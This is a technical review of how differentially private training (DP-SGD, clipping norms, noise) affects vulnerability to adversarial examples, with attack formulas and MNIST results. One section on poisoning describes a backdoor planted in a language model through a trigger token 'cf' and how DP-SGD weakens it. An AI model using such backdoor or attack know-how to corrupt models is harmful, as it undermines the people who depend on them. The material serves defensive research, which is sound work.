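# Adversarial vulnerability of differentially private models: how training noise and large clipping norms can raise attack success

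## Differential privacy, adversarial examples, and why one does not guarantee safety from the other

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any result of a computation only slightly. Engineers use it to train neural networks on sensitive data, such as medical images, so that the finished network reveals very little about any individual. Adversarial examples are a separate danger. They are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a trained network misclassify them. For instance, a small sticker on a stop sign can make a self-driving car classify the sign as a yield sign.

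For a long time, most researchers studied either privacy or adversarial robustness, but not both. Then Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that DP-trained networks could be easier to fool than ordinary ones. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tried a wider set of attacks and saw the same tendency, especially when strong training noise was combined with a large clipping norm, a setting of the private training algorithm. Understanding why a privacy method would have this side effect requires knowing what DP guarantees and how training achieves it.

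### What differential privacy promises

A training procedure M takes a dataset and returns a network. The procedure uses random numbers, so two runs on the same data can return different networks, and each dataset gives rise to a probability distribution over networks. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call two datasets D and D′ adjacent if one contains a single record that the other lacks. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every adjacent pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

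Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ = 0, an ε of 0.1 means that no outcome is more than about 1.1 times as likely with a given person's record as without it. The factor is 2.7 for ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8. The limit holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped, so when ε is small, someone who inspects the finished network learns little about whether the record was there. Together, ε and δ form the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy.

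The term δ allows a small probability that the ε limit fails. Abadi and colleagues want δ to be less than one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that picked one record at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with δ equal to that fraction.

The guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the training method, has the network's weights and may control all the other records. It also holds after any further computation on a DP result, a property called post-processing. The protection weakens gradually for groups of records. If δ = 0, swapping k records instead of one raises the factor from e^ε to e^(kε).

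### DP-SGD, the usual way to train with differential privacy

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, its weights θ, to turn an input x into a score for each possible class. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on x when the correct label is y. The ordinary training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, and repeats this thousands of times. A single unusual record can produce a very large gradient and so have a strong effect on the trained weights.

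One could train normally and add noise to the finished weights. Abadi and colleagues rejected this, because nobody has a tight measure of how much the final weights depend on one record. The noise would have to cover the worst case, and that much noise would ruin the network. They limit each record's influence at every step instead. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, starts from random weights and repeats the following:

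1. Sample a batch, picking each of the N training records independently with probability q. The expected batch size is B = qN.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch: gᵢ = ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ).
3. Clip each gradient to the clipping norm C, replacing gᵢ by gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖₂ / C). With C = 3, a gradient of length 12 shrinks to a quarter of its length and keeps its direction, while a gradient of length 2 passes unchanged.
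4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B to get a noisy average.
7. Move the weights against this average, by a distance that the learning rate sets.

Gradients have no natural upper limit, so each record's gradient is clipped to a norm of at most C before noise is added. One person's record can then shift the sum of the gradients by at most C, and noise proportional to C can hide a shift of that size.

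Each training step adds to the privacy loss, and an accounting procedure computes the total. Abadi and colleagues' accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26 for 10,000 steps with σ = 4, a sampling probability of 1% and δ = 10⁻⁵, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same run. The clipping norm scales the noise but does not affect this total.

The noise stops when training ends, so the finished network is an ordinary one that always gives the same answer to the same input.

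### Adversarial examples and how to count them

Write f(x) for the class that the network predicts for x. An adversarial example is an input x′ = x + β, with β small, for which the prediction is wrong although it was right for x. "Small" needs a measure, and two are common:

- the maximum norm, ‖β‖∞ = max |βᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single pixel;
- the Euclidean norm, ‖β‖₂ = √(Σ βᵢ²), which is the straight-line distance between the two images.

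The perturbation size, γ, is the maximum distance an attack may move an input, measured in the chosen norm. Values of γ in the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm are not directly comparable. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes every pixel by 0.1, the change measures 0.1 in the maximum norm and 2.8 in the Euclidean norm.

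Researchers report the result of an attack as an attack success rate or as robust accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors at a given γ. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. If inputs that the network already gets wrong stay wrong, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy times one minus the success rate. For example, if two networks have accuracies of 99% and 90% and an attack has a 50% success rate against each, their robust accuracies are 49.5% and 45%. This difference comes entirely from the extra mistakes the second network makes without an attack.

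DP usually lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs somewhat, so a private network can have lower accuracy under attack without being more vulnerable. Boenisch and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking 1,000 test images that the network being tested had classified correctly. Tursynbek and colleagues plot accuracy under attack, so readers have to check whether the gap between private and non-private networks grows beyond its starting size as the attack gets stronger.

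### Four attacks

Most attacks rely on the input gradient, ∇ₓL, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. An attacker uses it to change the input so that the loss rises while the weights stay fixed, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed data.

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

x′ = x + γ · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The sign function keeps only whether each pixel should increase or decrease. A maximum-norm limit lets every pixel change by up to γ, regardless of how much the others change. If the loss were linear in the input, changing every pixel by the full γ would raise it the most. Real losses are nonlinear, so a single large step can miss the changes that would raise the loss the most.

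Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π(x′ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′ₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to within γ of the original if it is further away than that. In the maximum norm, Π reduces any pixel change larger than γ to γ. Tursynbek and colleagues start the attack at x itself, while Boenisch and colleagues start it at a point in the permitted region around x.

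The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) has no fixed γ. It looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ),

where Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i. The first part keeps the image close to the original. The second part falls as class t overtakes its best rival, and stops falling once t leads by κ. A binary search finds the constant c that balances the two. Boenisch and colleagues file CW under "optimization-based" attacks, apart from the gradient-based ones, but the optimiser still needs the network's gradients to know which way to move.

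Only the Boundary Attack does not use gradients. It solves a similar problem, minimising ‖x′ − x‖₂ while keeping f(x′) ≠ f(x), but needs only the network's predicted class. It starts from an input that the network already misclassifies, which may look nothing like x. It then takes random steps along the decision boundary, staying on the misclassified side while moving closer to x. The attack is slow, but it still works under gradient masking, where a network's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples lie nearby.

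Papers on this topic use the symbol ε in different ways. Boenisch and colleagues use it for both the privacy budget and the perturbation size of an attack, while Tursynbek and colleagues write a script E for the budget and a plain ε for the perturbation size. A curve labelled "ε = 0.3" may therefore refer to a change of 0.3 per pixel rather than a privacy budget. Using γ for the perturbation size reserves ε for privacy.

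### A changed record and a changed input

The two sides of the DP inequality differ in one thing, the dataset. Now take any fixed test image x and let the trained network classify it. The predicted label is a further computation on the network, so by post-processing it inherits the guarantee. Writing M(D)(x) for the label that x receives after training on D,

Pr[M(D)(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′)(x) = y] + δ.

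Differential privacy limits how much the distribution of a model's prediction on a fixed input x can change when one training record changes. An adversarial example instead involves one trained network and two inputs, and no value of ε, however small, limits how much the prediction can change between them.

A training procedure that ignores its dataset and always returns the same network, built beforehand from public images, satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = 0. This is the strongest possible privacy guarantee, yet the network can be as easy to fool as any other. Robustness does not guarantee privacy either. Adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, makes a network harder to fool, but earlier work that Boenisch and colleagues review found that this also makes it easier to tell whether a given record was in the training data.

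The privacy guarantee alone does not show whether a network is more or less vulnerable to adversarial examples. Any effect of DP-SGD on how easily a network can be fooled comes from how clipping and noise change the weights, and two networks with the same ε can differ in vulnerability.

### Poisoning, where differential privacy does help

There is an attack that the guarantee speaks to directly. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training set, hoping to shape the network that comes out. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a limit on this. Let J(D) be a non-negative number that measures how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants; the attacker tries to push it down. If training satisfies DP with δ = 0 and the attacker changes at most k records to produce a poisoned set D̃, then

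J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

The proof changes one record at a time. Each change alters the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can reduce the average cost J by at most the same factor, and k changes can reduce J by a factor of at most e^(kε). To reduce J tenfold, an attacker must change at least 3 records at ε = 1 and at least 24 at ε = 0.1. When δ is above zero, the limit is weaker, and a finite number of changes may reduce the cost to zero.

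Those are small numbers for a dataset with tens of thousands of records. DP training seems to resist poisoning better than the theorem guarantees, as Ma and colleagues noticed in their experiments. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) offers a mechanical explanation: poisoned examples tend to produce gradients that are longer than those of clean examples and point in different directions. Clipping cuts the extra length, and noise obscures the difference in direction.

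In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested this on a language model with three billion parameters, which they trained on 67,349 records to classify sentences as positive or negative. The attack was a backdoor, a form of poisoning in which the attacker adds a trigger to some training records and gives them all the same label, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. The trigger was the meaningless token "cf". The table gives the share of test sentences containing the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

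| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD blocks the backdoor almost completely when 67 records are poisoned but is useless when 3,367 are. Waheed and colleagues explain that a few dozen records are outliers which clipping and noise can suppress, while a few thousand form a group whose gradients point the same way, and limiting each record's influence does not limit the group's. They connect this pattern with the theorem of Ma and colleagues. The theorem is consistent with protection weakening as more records are poisoned, but it does not explain why protection is so strong at 67 records. With that many records and ε = 1, it would let the attacker reduce the objective it is minimising by a factor of e^67, roughly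 10²⁹, which amounts to no protection. The backdoor was therefore stopped by the way DP-SGD behaved on this task, not by the formal guarantee.

The benefit is not universal, either. Waheed and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Matthew Jagielski and Alina Oprea in which private models were sometimes more susceptible to poisoning than undefended ones. In federated learning, where many devices train one model together, noise weakens a backdoor but may also hide the statistical traces a defender would use to detect it, according to *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026).

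A full backdoor attack alters both the training data and the test input, and certifying a model against these changes involves two separate problems. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses DP-SGD to cover a limited number of added or removed training records. The training noise does not cover changes to the test image, so the method also adds Gaussian noise to the image at prediction time to cover changes up to a fixed bound.

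### PixelDP: the same mathematics, applied to pixels

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) applies the definition of DP to a single image instead of a dataset. Its method, PixelDP, treats the image as the database and each pixel as a record. The network's scores must be random, and their distribution must barely change when someone alters the pixels within a set distance γ. Here ε and δ describe how close the score distributions for two nearby images are, and do not measure the privacy of the training records.

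To get there, Lecuyer and colleagues insert a layer of random noise near the start of the network. They set its strength in proportion to γ and to the greatest amount by which the preceding layers can magnify a change in the image. Post-processing carries the guarantee through all the later layers, however complicated they are. For each class k, let E[Aₖ(x)] be the average score over many draws of the noise. The DP inequality then gives, for any image x′ within reach of the attacker,

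E[Aₖ(x′)] ≥ (E[Aₖ(x)] − δ) / e^ε,

and for every rival class i,

E[Aᵢ(x′)] ≤ e^ε · E[Aᵢ(x)] + δ.

The attacker can push the winning score down only to a known floor and a rival's score up only to a known ceiling. If the floor lies above every ceiling, no attack of that size can change the answer. This is certain to be so when

E[Aₖ(x)] > e^(2ε) · (largest rival's average score) + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

The condition is hard to meet. Lecuyer and colleagues built their networks for ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. At these values, if the runner-up has an average score of 0.05, the winner needs more than about 0.56. If the runner-up has 0.10, no certificate is possible at the distance corresponding to ε = 1, because the winner would need 0.92 and can have at most 0.90. Smaller attacks correspond to a smaller ε, so the same image may still qualify for a certificate at a shorter distance.

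In practice, nobody can compute the averages exactly, so PixelDP estimates them from repeated runs, typically about 300 per image for a certificate. The result holds with high probability, which more runs can increase. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the method achieved a certified accuracy of 59% against any Euclidean change smaller than 0.09. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies against such changes. The method lowered ordinary accuracy from 77.5% to 68.3%. Under an actual CW attack of size 0.5, the undefended network's accuracy dropped to 11%, while the PixelDP network's stayed above 60%. The method did much less well against maximum-norm attacks. Later researchers developed the idea of averaging predictions over noise into randomized smoothing.

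Lecuyer and colleagues state explicitly that neither PixelDP nor DP-SGD provides the other's guarantee, although the two are easy to confuse because they share a definition and a noise distribution. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) likewise notes that PixelDP does not protect the training data. PixelDP adds noise every time the network classifies an image, and its certificate depends on that noise. DP-SGD adds noise to the weight updates during training, so the noise affects the finished network only through its weights.

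## How the clipping norm sets the amount of noise in the weights

The noise added in training has standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier and C is the clipping norm. Raising C from 1 to 10 therefore makes the noise ten times as large, but leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged if σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps stay fixed. The effect of the larger noise depends on the size of the gradients relative to C.

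### Why C is not part of the privacy budget

The privacy guarantee depends on the ratio of the noise's standard deviation, σC, to the largest shift that one record can cause, C. This ratio is σ for any C, as dividing the noisy sum by C shows. The division is post-processing, so it leaves the guarantee intact, and afterwards each record contributes a vector of length at most 1, with noise of standard deviation σ. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) train their networks with this division in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*.

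*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, lists three quantities that determine ε once δ is chosen: the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps. Optax, a library of training algorithms, has a tutorial called *Differentially private convolutional neural network on MNIST*, in which the function that computes ε does not use the clipping norm. Two papers can therefore report the same ε for networks whose weights received very different amounts of noise.

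### Gradients longer than C and gradients shorter than C

Let η be the learning rate, B the batch size and ξ a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1. If every gradient in the batch is longer than C, clipping cuts each one to length C, and the weights change by

Δθ = −(ηC/B) · (Σ gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ + σξ).

Here C multiplies both the signal and the noise, and it appears only in the product ηC. Halving C and doubling η gives the same step, so C acts as a second learning rate.

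If every gradient is shorter than C, clipping does nothing, and the change is

Δθ = −(η/B) · (Σ gᵢ + σCξ).

Only the noise now depends on C, so raising C from 5 to 10 doubles the noise without increasing the signal. A lower learning rate cannot restore the signal-to-noise ratio within a step, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

In *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026) used a continuous-time model of training to derive how the clipping norm C affects the loss over a whole run. When DP-SGD clips every gradient, their bound on the loss falls at a speed proportional to C, towards a floor that is also proportional to C. The learning rate has the same two effects. When DP-SGD clips nothing, C does not affect the speed, and the privacy noise raises the floor in proportion to C². These results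 assume that the gradient of the loss is zero only at the minimum, which need not be true for neural networks.

Real batches contain some gradients longer than the clipping norm C and some shorter, and the proportions change during training. Gradients usually get shorter as the network learns, so a value of C that clips nearly all of them at first may clip few by the end, while the noise stays the same size.

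### Trading the clipping norm against the learning rate

*How to DP-fy ML* presents a grid of image-classification runs adapted from *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (2022). With noise, the best accuracies lie on a diagonal where the product of the learning rate η and the clipping norm C is constant. The diagonal ends where C exceeds the length of the gradients, after which accuracy quickly drops to zero. Without noise, C can grow indefinitely with no loss of accuracy, and the best learning rate stops changing. The two sets of runs differ only in the noise, so the noise must cause the diagonal to end.

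Accuracy falls even more sharply with a large C when the learning rate is unchanged. In *Automatic Clipping*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained privately on ImageNet fell from 45% to 31% when C was doubled, and to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, when C was quadrupled. Noise is probably only part of the reason, since a larger C also lengthens the steps, and Bu and colleagues point to a similar drop in runs without noise.

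Retuning the learning rate does not make up for every choice of C. *SoK* (2026) tested clipping norms of 1, 3, 5 and 10 with five learning rates on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, at ε = 1. The best pair was C = 3 with a learning rate of 0.15. Lowering the learning rate did not fix the runs at C = 10, as one would expect if most gradients were shorter than 10. Accuracy at C = 1 was 2% lower than at C = 3, which *SoK* attributes to too much clipping. But matching the best pair's ηC at C = 1 would have required a learning rate of 0.45, and the highest one tested was 0.15.

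Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues derive the same trade-off in theory. For plain SGD, when privacy noise dominates, the learning rate that minimises their bound is proportional to ε/C. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, and Bu and colleagues prove that this cancels C if every gradient has been scaled to length C.

Boenisch and colleagues used plain SGD and kept the learning rate at 0.05 for every C. Raising C from 1 to 10 therefore multiplied both the noise and the maximum step length by ten, and either change may explain a difference in vulnerability between the two groups of networks.

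### Small clipping norms and automatic clipping

Once C is below nearly all gradient lengths, a higher learning rate can fully make up for lowering it further. Raising C above those lengths adds noise for no benefit, so it is safer to set C too low than too high. Bu and colleagues noticed that the best private results at the time already used small values, with C = 0.1 for the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa and C = 1 for ImageNet. In the GPT-2 runs, C = 0.1 shortened every gradient at every step.

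If every gradient ends up with length C, C doesn't need to be tuned separately from the learning rate. Bu and colleagues removed C with a method called automatic clipping, which replaces each gradient gᵢ by gᵢ / (‖gᵢ‖ + 0.01) and adds noise of standard deviation σ to the sum. The rescaled gradient has a length just below 1 unless gᵢ is tiny. Searching over learning rates alone, instead of pairs of learning rate and clipping norm, reduced the computation for tuning about fivefold in their language-model experiments.

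However, normalising discards most of the information in a gradient's length. Suppose a single weight receives a gradient of +6 from one example and −1 from each of two others. The true sum is +4, but after normalisation it is about −1, and the weight moves the wrong way. Normalised gradients can also cancel exactly, so that training stalls although the true gradient is not zero. Bu and colleagues added the constant 0.01 to avoid such stalls, since it lets very small gradients stay smaller than large ones. The effect is weak, because a gradient of length 0.01 becomes 0.5 and one of length 1 becomes 0.99, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to a twofold one. *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (2022) criticises the extra weight this method gives to small gradients and proposes a different weighting.

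Ordinary clipping with a small C has the same bias. In *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023) avoid it by constraining a network's layers so that its gradients have a provable maximum length. This maximum replaces C in setting the noise, so the noise is again too large if the maximum is far above the actual gradient lengths.

### Choosing C in practice

*How to DP-fy ML* recommends first training with clipping but no noise, trying values of the clipping norm C on a logarithmic scale, and keeping the smallest one that lowers accuracy only slightly. The practitioner then adds the noise and tunes the learning rate. *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* advises against making C much smaller than this, because the high learning rate it would then require can make training unstable.

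Every tuning run on private data reveals a little about that data, and *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a long search as prohibitively expensive in privacy. Recent work therefore tries to set C with little or no search:

- *MOMENT-DP* (2026) measures the gradients of 200 public examples, sets C to their median length and leaves it there.
- *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019) introduced a method that is still in use, in which C follows a chosen quantile of the update lengths as training goes on.
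- *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) adjusts C by feedback during training.
- Bu and Liu (2025), in *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy*, combine automatic clipping with an automatic learning-rate schedule, which leaves neither number to tune.

All of this advice is meant to improve accuracy. In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) found that the pair of C and η that gives the best accuracy does not give the best robustness.

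### A worked example with the MNIST settings

Boenisch and colleagues trained on 60,000 images in batches of 250 for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. That makes 240 steps per epoch and 12,000 in all. With a learning rate of 0.05, the noise that each weight receives per step has standard deviation

0.05 × σC / 250 = 0.0002 × σC.

If nothing pulls the weights back, these independent disturbances accumulate as a random walk. Their variances add, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps, here to about 110 times that of a single step.

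| σ | C | Noise per weight in one step | Accumulated over 12,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.00026 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.066 |
| 1.3 | 10 | 0.0026 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.66 |

Raising the clipping norm C from 1 to 10 multiplies the noise by ten without strengthening privacy, whereas raising the noise multiplier σ from 1.3 to 3 strengthens privacy and multiplies the noise by 2.3.

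The study used TensorFlow, which by default gives the weights in the largest layer of the smaller network random starting values with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The accumulated noise is about half of 0.06 in the first row and about eleven times 0.06 in the last.

A network can still be accurate with more accumulated noise. The Optax tutorial trains the same kind of network with C = 1.5, σ = 1.3 and a learning rate of 0.25 for 15 epochs. The same arithmetic gives accumulated noise of 0.11, four times the figure in the first row, yet the tutorial lists an accuracy of about 95%. Its higher learning rate amplifies the signal along with the noise, so the comparison has to account for both.

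The smaller of Boenisch and colleagues' two networks, which they call "custom", has 26,010 weights if its last layer has ten outputs, one per digit. (Their table prints 32 outputs, which would make 26,736 weights, but the Optax version has ten.) In a network with d weights, the noise vector has a typical length of σC√d. For this network, at σ = 1.3, that is about 210C. The sum of 250 clipped gradients has a length of at most 250C, and reaches that only if every gradient is at least C long before clipping and all point the same way. If the clipped gradients each had length C and were all at right angles to one another, their sum would be only about 16C long.

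The next table shows both regimes, assuming 250 gradients of length 2 that all point the same way, which is the most favourable case for the signal.

| C | Length of the summed signal | Length of the noise (σ = 1.3) | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 | 105 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 250 | 210 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 500 | 419 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,048 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 500 | 2,097 | 0.24 |

Up to C = 2 the ratio stays the same. Above that, the signal has reached its limit and the noise keeps growing.

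A network can still learn when the noise vector is longer than the signal. The noise vector is long because it has a small component in each of 26,010 directions, but its standard deviation along the signal's direction is only 1.3C. The noise also changes direction at random from step to step, while a consistent signal accumulates. De and colleagues used DP-SGD to train a 40-layer network that reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at ε = 8, where the previous best was 71.7%. Their result counters the argument, made earlier by several researchers, that large networks must do badly under DP-SGD because the noise vector lengthens with the number of weights.

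### What the random walk leaves out

The largest omission is the pull of the loss. When noise pushes a weight to a value that raises the loss, later gradients push it back. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues calculated the balance for a bowl-shaped (quadratic) loss without clipping. In a direction with curvature λ, the privacy noise settles at a standard deviation of

(σC/B) · √(η/(2λ)).

With λ = 1, σ = 1.3 and C = 10, this is about 0.008, compared with 0.28 for the random walk. Over 12,000 steps, the random walk is a good approximation only in directions where λ is well below 1/600. The loss is almost flat in these directions, so the weights can move far without much effect on the training loss.

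The settled noise in this formula is still proportional to C. If DP-SGD clips every gradient, however, the pull back towards the minimum is also proportional to C, and the settled noise in the same model grows only in proportion to √C. A tenfold increase in C would then raise the settled noise by a factor of about three.

The random walk also leaves out the randomness from sampling batches and the noise's effect on the gradients, although each disturbed weight changes the gradients of all later steps. Finally, it treats all weights alike, but a shift of 0.28 is large for a weight that started near 0.06 and modest for one in the small output layer, where TensorFlow's default starting values have a standard deviation of about 0.22.

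## Attack experiments on MNIST

Only attacks on trained networks can show whether more noise in the weights makes a network easier to fool. Two groups ran such attacks on MNIST, whose test set has 10,000 images. In December 2020, Tursynbek and colleagues compared one private setting in detail with ordinary training. Five months later, Boenisch and colleagues tested ten combinations of σ and C on two kinds of network and added attacks the earlier study had not used. Both groups used the same learning rate and number of epochs and almost the same batch size, so their results are easy to compare.

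### One private network against an ordinary one

Tursynbek and colleagues used a version of LeNet, an early design for reading handwritten digits. Its first layers scan the image with small filters, and its last layers combine the results into ten scores. The researchers trained one copy with ordinary SGD and another with DP-SGD at σ = 1.3 and C = 1, which gives a privacy budget of ε < 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The ordinary network classified 99.14% of unmodified test images correctly, and the private one 96.53%.

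FGSM widened the accuracy gap between the two networks from 2.6 points before the attack to as much as 15.4 points at γ = 0.12, and the gap grew at every perturbation size tested. An attack with the same success rate against both networks would have narrowed it.

The next table gives the accuracies under PGD. Its last two columns give the attack success rates calculated from these accuracies, assuming that images a network already misclassifies stay misclassified under attack.

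| γ | PGD steps | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, DP-SGD | Implied success, SGD | Implied success, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 80.63% | 61.10% | 18.7% | 36.7% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 80.44% | 60.89% | 18.9% | 36.9% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 15.84% | 7.88% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 10.15% | 4.36% | 89.8% | 95.5% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 3.06% | 1.38% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| 0.3 | 40 | 1.00% | 0.23% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

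At γ = 0.1, PGD fooled the private network about twice as often as the ordinary one. At γ = 0.3 with 40 steps, the accuracy gap was under one point because PGD fooled both networks on nearly every image, though the ordinary network still classified about four times as many images correctly as the private one. Tursynbek and colleagues based their conclusion on the two smaller values of γ, where the gap was more than 2.6 points. PGD also needed fewer steps to change the private network's answer.

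Tursynbek and colleagues then trained networks with other values of σ and C. Raising either value made accuracy fall faster under FGSM, but at C = 3 and above, accuracy levelled off under strong attacks. They interpreted this as a gain in robustness, while Boenisch and colleagues later attributed it to gradient masking.

Since C sets both the clipping and the noise, Tursynbek and colleagues tried to separate their effects. They varied C for the clipping alone and kept the standard deviation of the noise at σ instead of σC. Networks with a smaller C were then less robust to FGSM, the opposite of what happens when the noise grows with C.

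They attribute this to clipping itself, but when C is below the gradient lengths, lowering it also shrinks the summed signal while the noise here stays the same. With an unchanged learning rate and number of epochs, the network also makes less progress towards a good solution. The privacy guarantee changes too, because a network with noise of 1.3 and a clipping norm of 0.5 has a noise multiplier of 2.6. The smaller-C networks may therefore have been easier to fool because noise made up more of each update.

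Tursynbek and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 but did not compare the networks under attack. Before any attack, the ordinary network was 81.3% accurate and the private one 70.1%, and they judged this gap too large for accuracies under attack to be informative.

### Eleven training settings and two architectures

Boenisch and colleagues trained their own version of LeNet and the smaller "custom" network. Going by the layers they list, LeNet has about 941,000 weights, 36 times as many as the custom network. LeNet shrinks the image between layers by averaging neighbouring values, while the custom network keeps the largest of them.

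They drew σ from 0, 1.3, 2 and 3, and C from 1, 3, 5 and 10. Of the sixteen possible combinations, they report ten: all four values of C at σ = 1.3, and all four values of σ at C = 1 and at C = 10. With ordinary SGD as the baseline, that makes eleven networks per architecture. Eight of the ten combinations are private. The other two have σ = 0, which means clipping without noise and therefore no privacy guarantee.

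Each test attacked 1,000 correctly classified images, with PGD in the maximum norm and with the Boundary Attack and CW in the Euclidean norm.

PGD ran for 40 steps at perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.5. It fooled every private LeNet more often than the ordinary one, in line with Tursynbek and colleagues' result. On the custom architecture, private networks with σ = 1.3 were at least as hard to fool as the ordinary network when C was 1, the setting Tursynbek and colleagues had tested, or 3. They were easier to fool only when C was 5 or 10.

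At C = 1, changing σ made little difference to PGD's success on either architecture. At C = 10, more noise made LeNet more vulnerable. The custom networks with σ = 2 or 3 and C = 10 seemed to resist PGD, whose success rate levelled off below 100% even with many more steps at γ = 0.3. The Boundary Attack's success rate against these networks did not level off in this way.

### Boundary Attack results

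Boenisch and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack, which does not use gradients, for 25,000 iterations. Running it longer produced no more successes. A change of Euclidean size 1, spread evenly over all 784 pixels, would alter each pixel by about 0.036 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| σ | C | LeNet, size 1 | LeNet, size 2 | Custom, size 1 | Custom, size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | 27.5% | 79.4% | 19.1% | 83.2% |
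| 1.3 | 1 | 38.5% | 75.7% | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| 1.3 | 3 | 41.3% | 81.3% | 26.6% | 77.6% |
| 1.3 | 5 | 49.7% | 82.1% | 51.3% | 94.2% |
| 1.3 | 10 | 57.2% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 38.0% | 71.3% | 19.5% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 36.3% | 76.7% | 22.6% | 72.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 40.9% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 74.1% |
| 0 | 10 | 41.2% | 77.9% | 17.0% | 71.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 65.2% | 94.7% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 91.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

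The four networks with σ = 1.3 in each column have the same privacy guarantee, but raising C from 1 to 10 increased the attack's success rate at size 1 from 38.5% to 57.2% on LeNet and from 21.6% to 86.9% on the custom network. Strengthening privacy at C = 1 by raising σ from 1.3 to 3 added only 2.4 points on LeNet and 4.4 on the custom network. At C = 10, the same increase in σ added 34.3 points on LeNet and 6.7 on the custom network, where the attack already succeeded on most images at σ = 1.3.

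At size 2, three of the eight private LeNets and four of the eight private custom networks resisted the attack better than the ordinary network (the SGD baseline). Boenisch and colleagues write that only networks with C = 1 or σ = 0 beat the baseline at this size, but in their results the custom network with σ = 1.3 and C = 3 also does, with an attack success rate of 77.6% against 83.2%.

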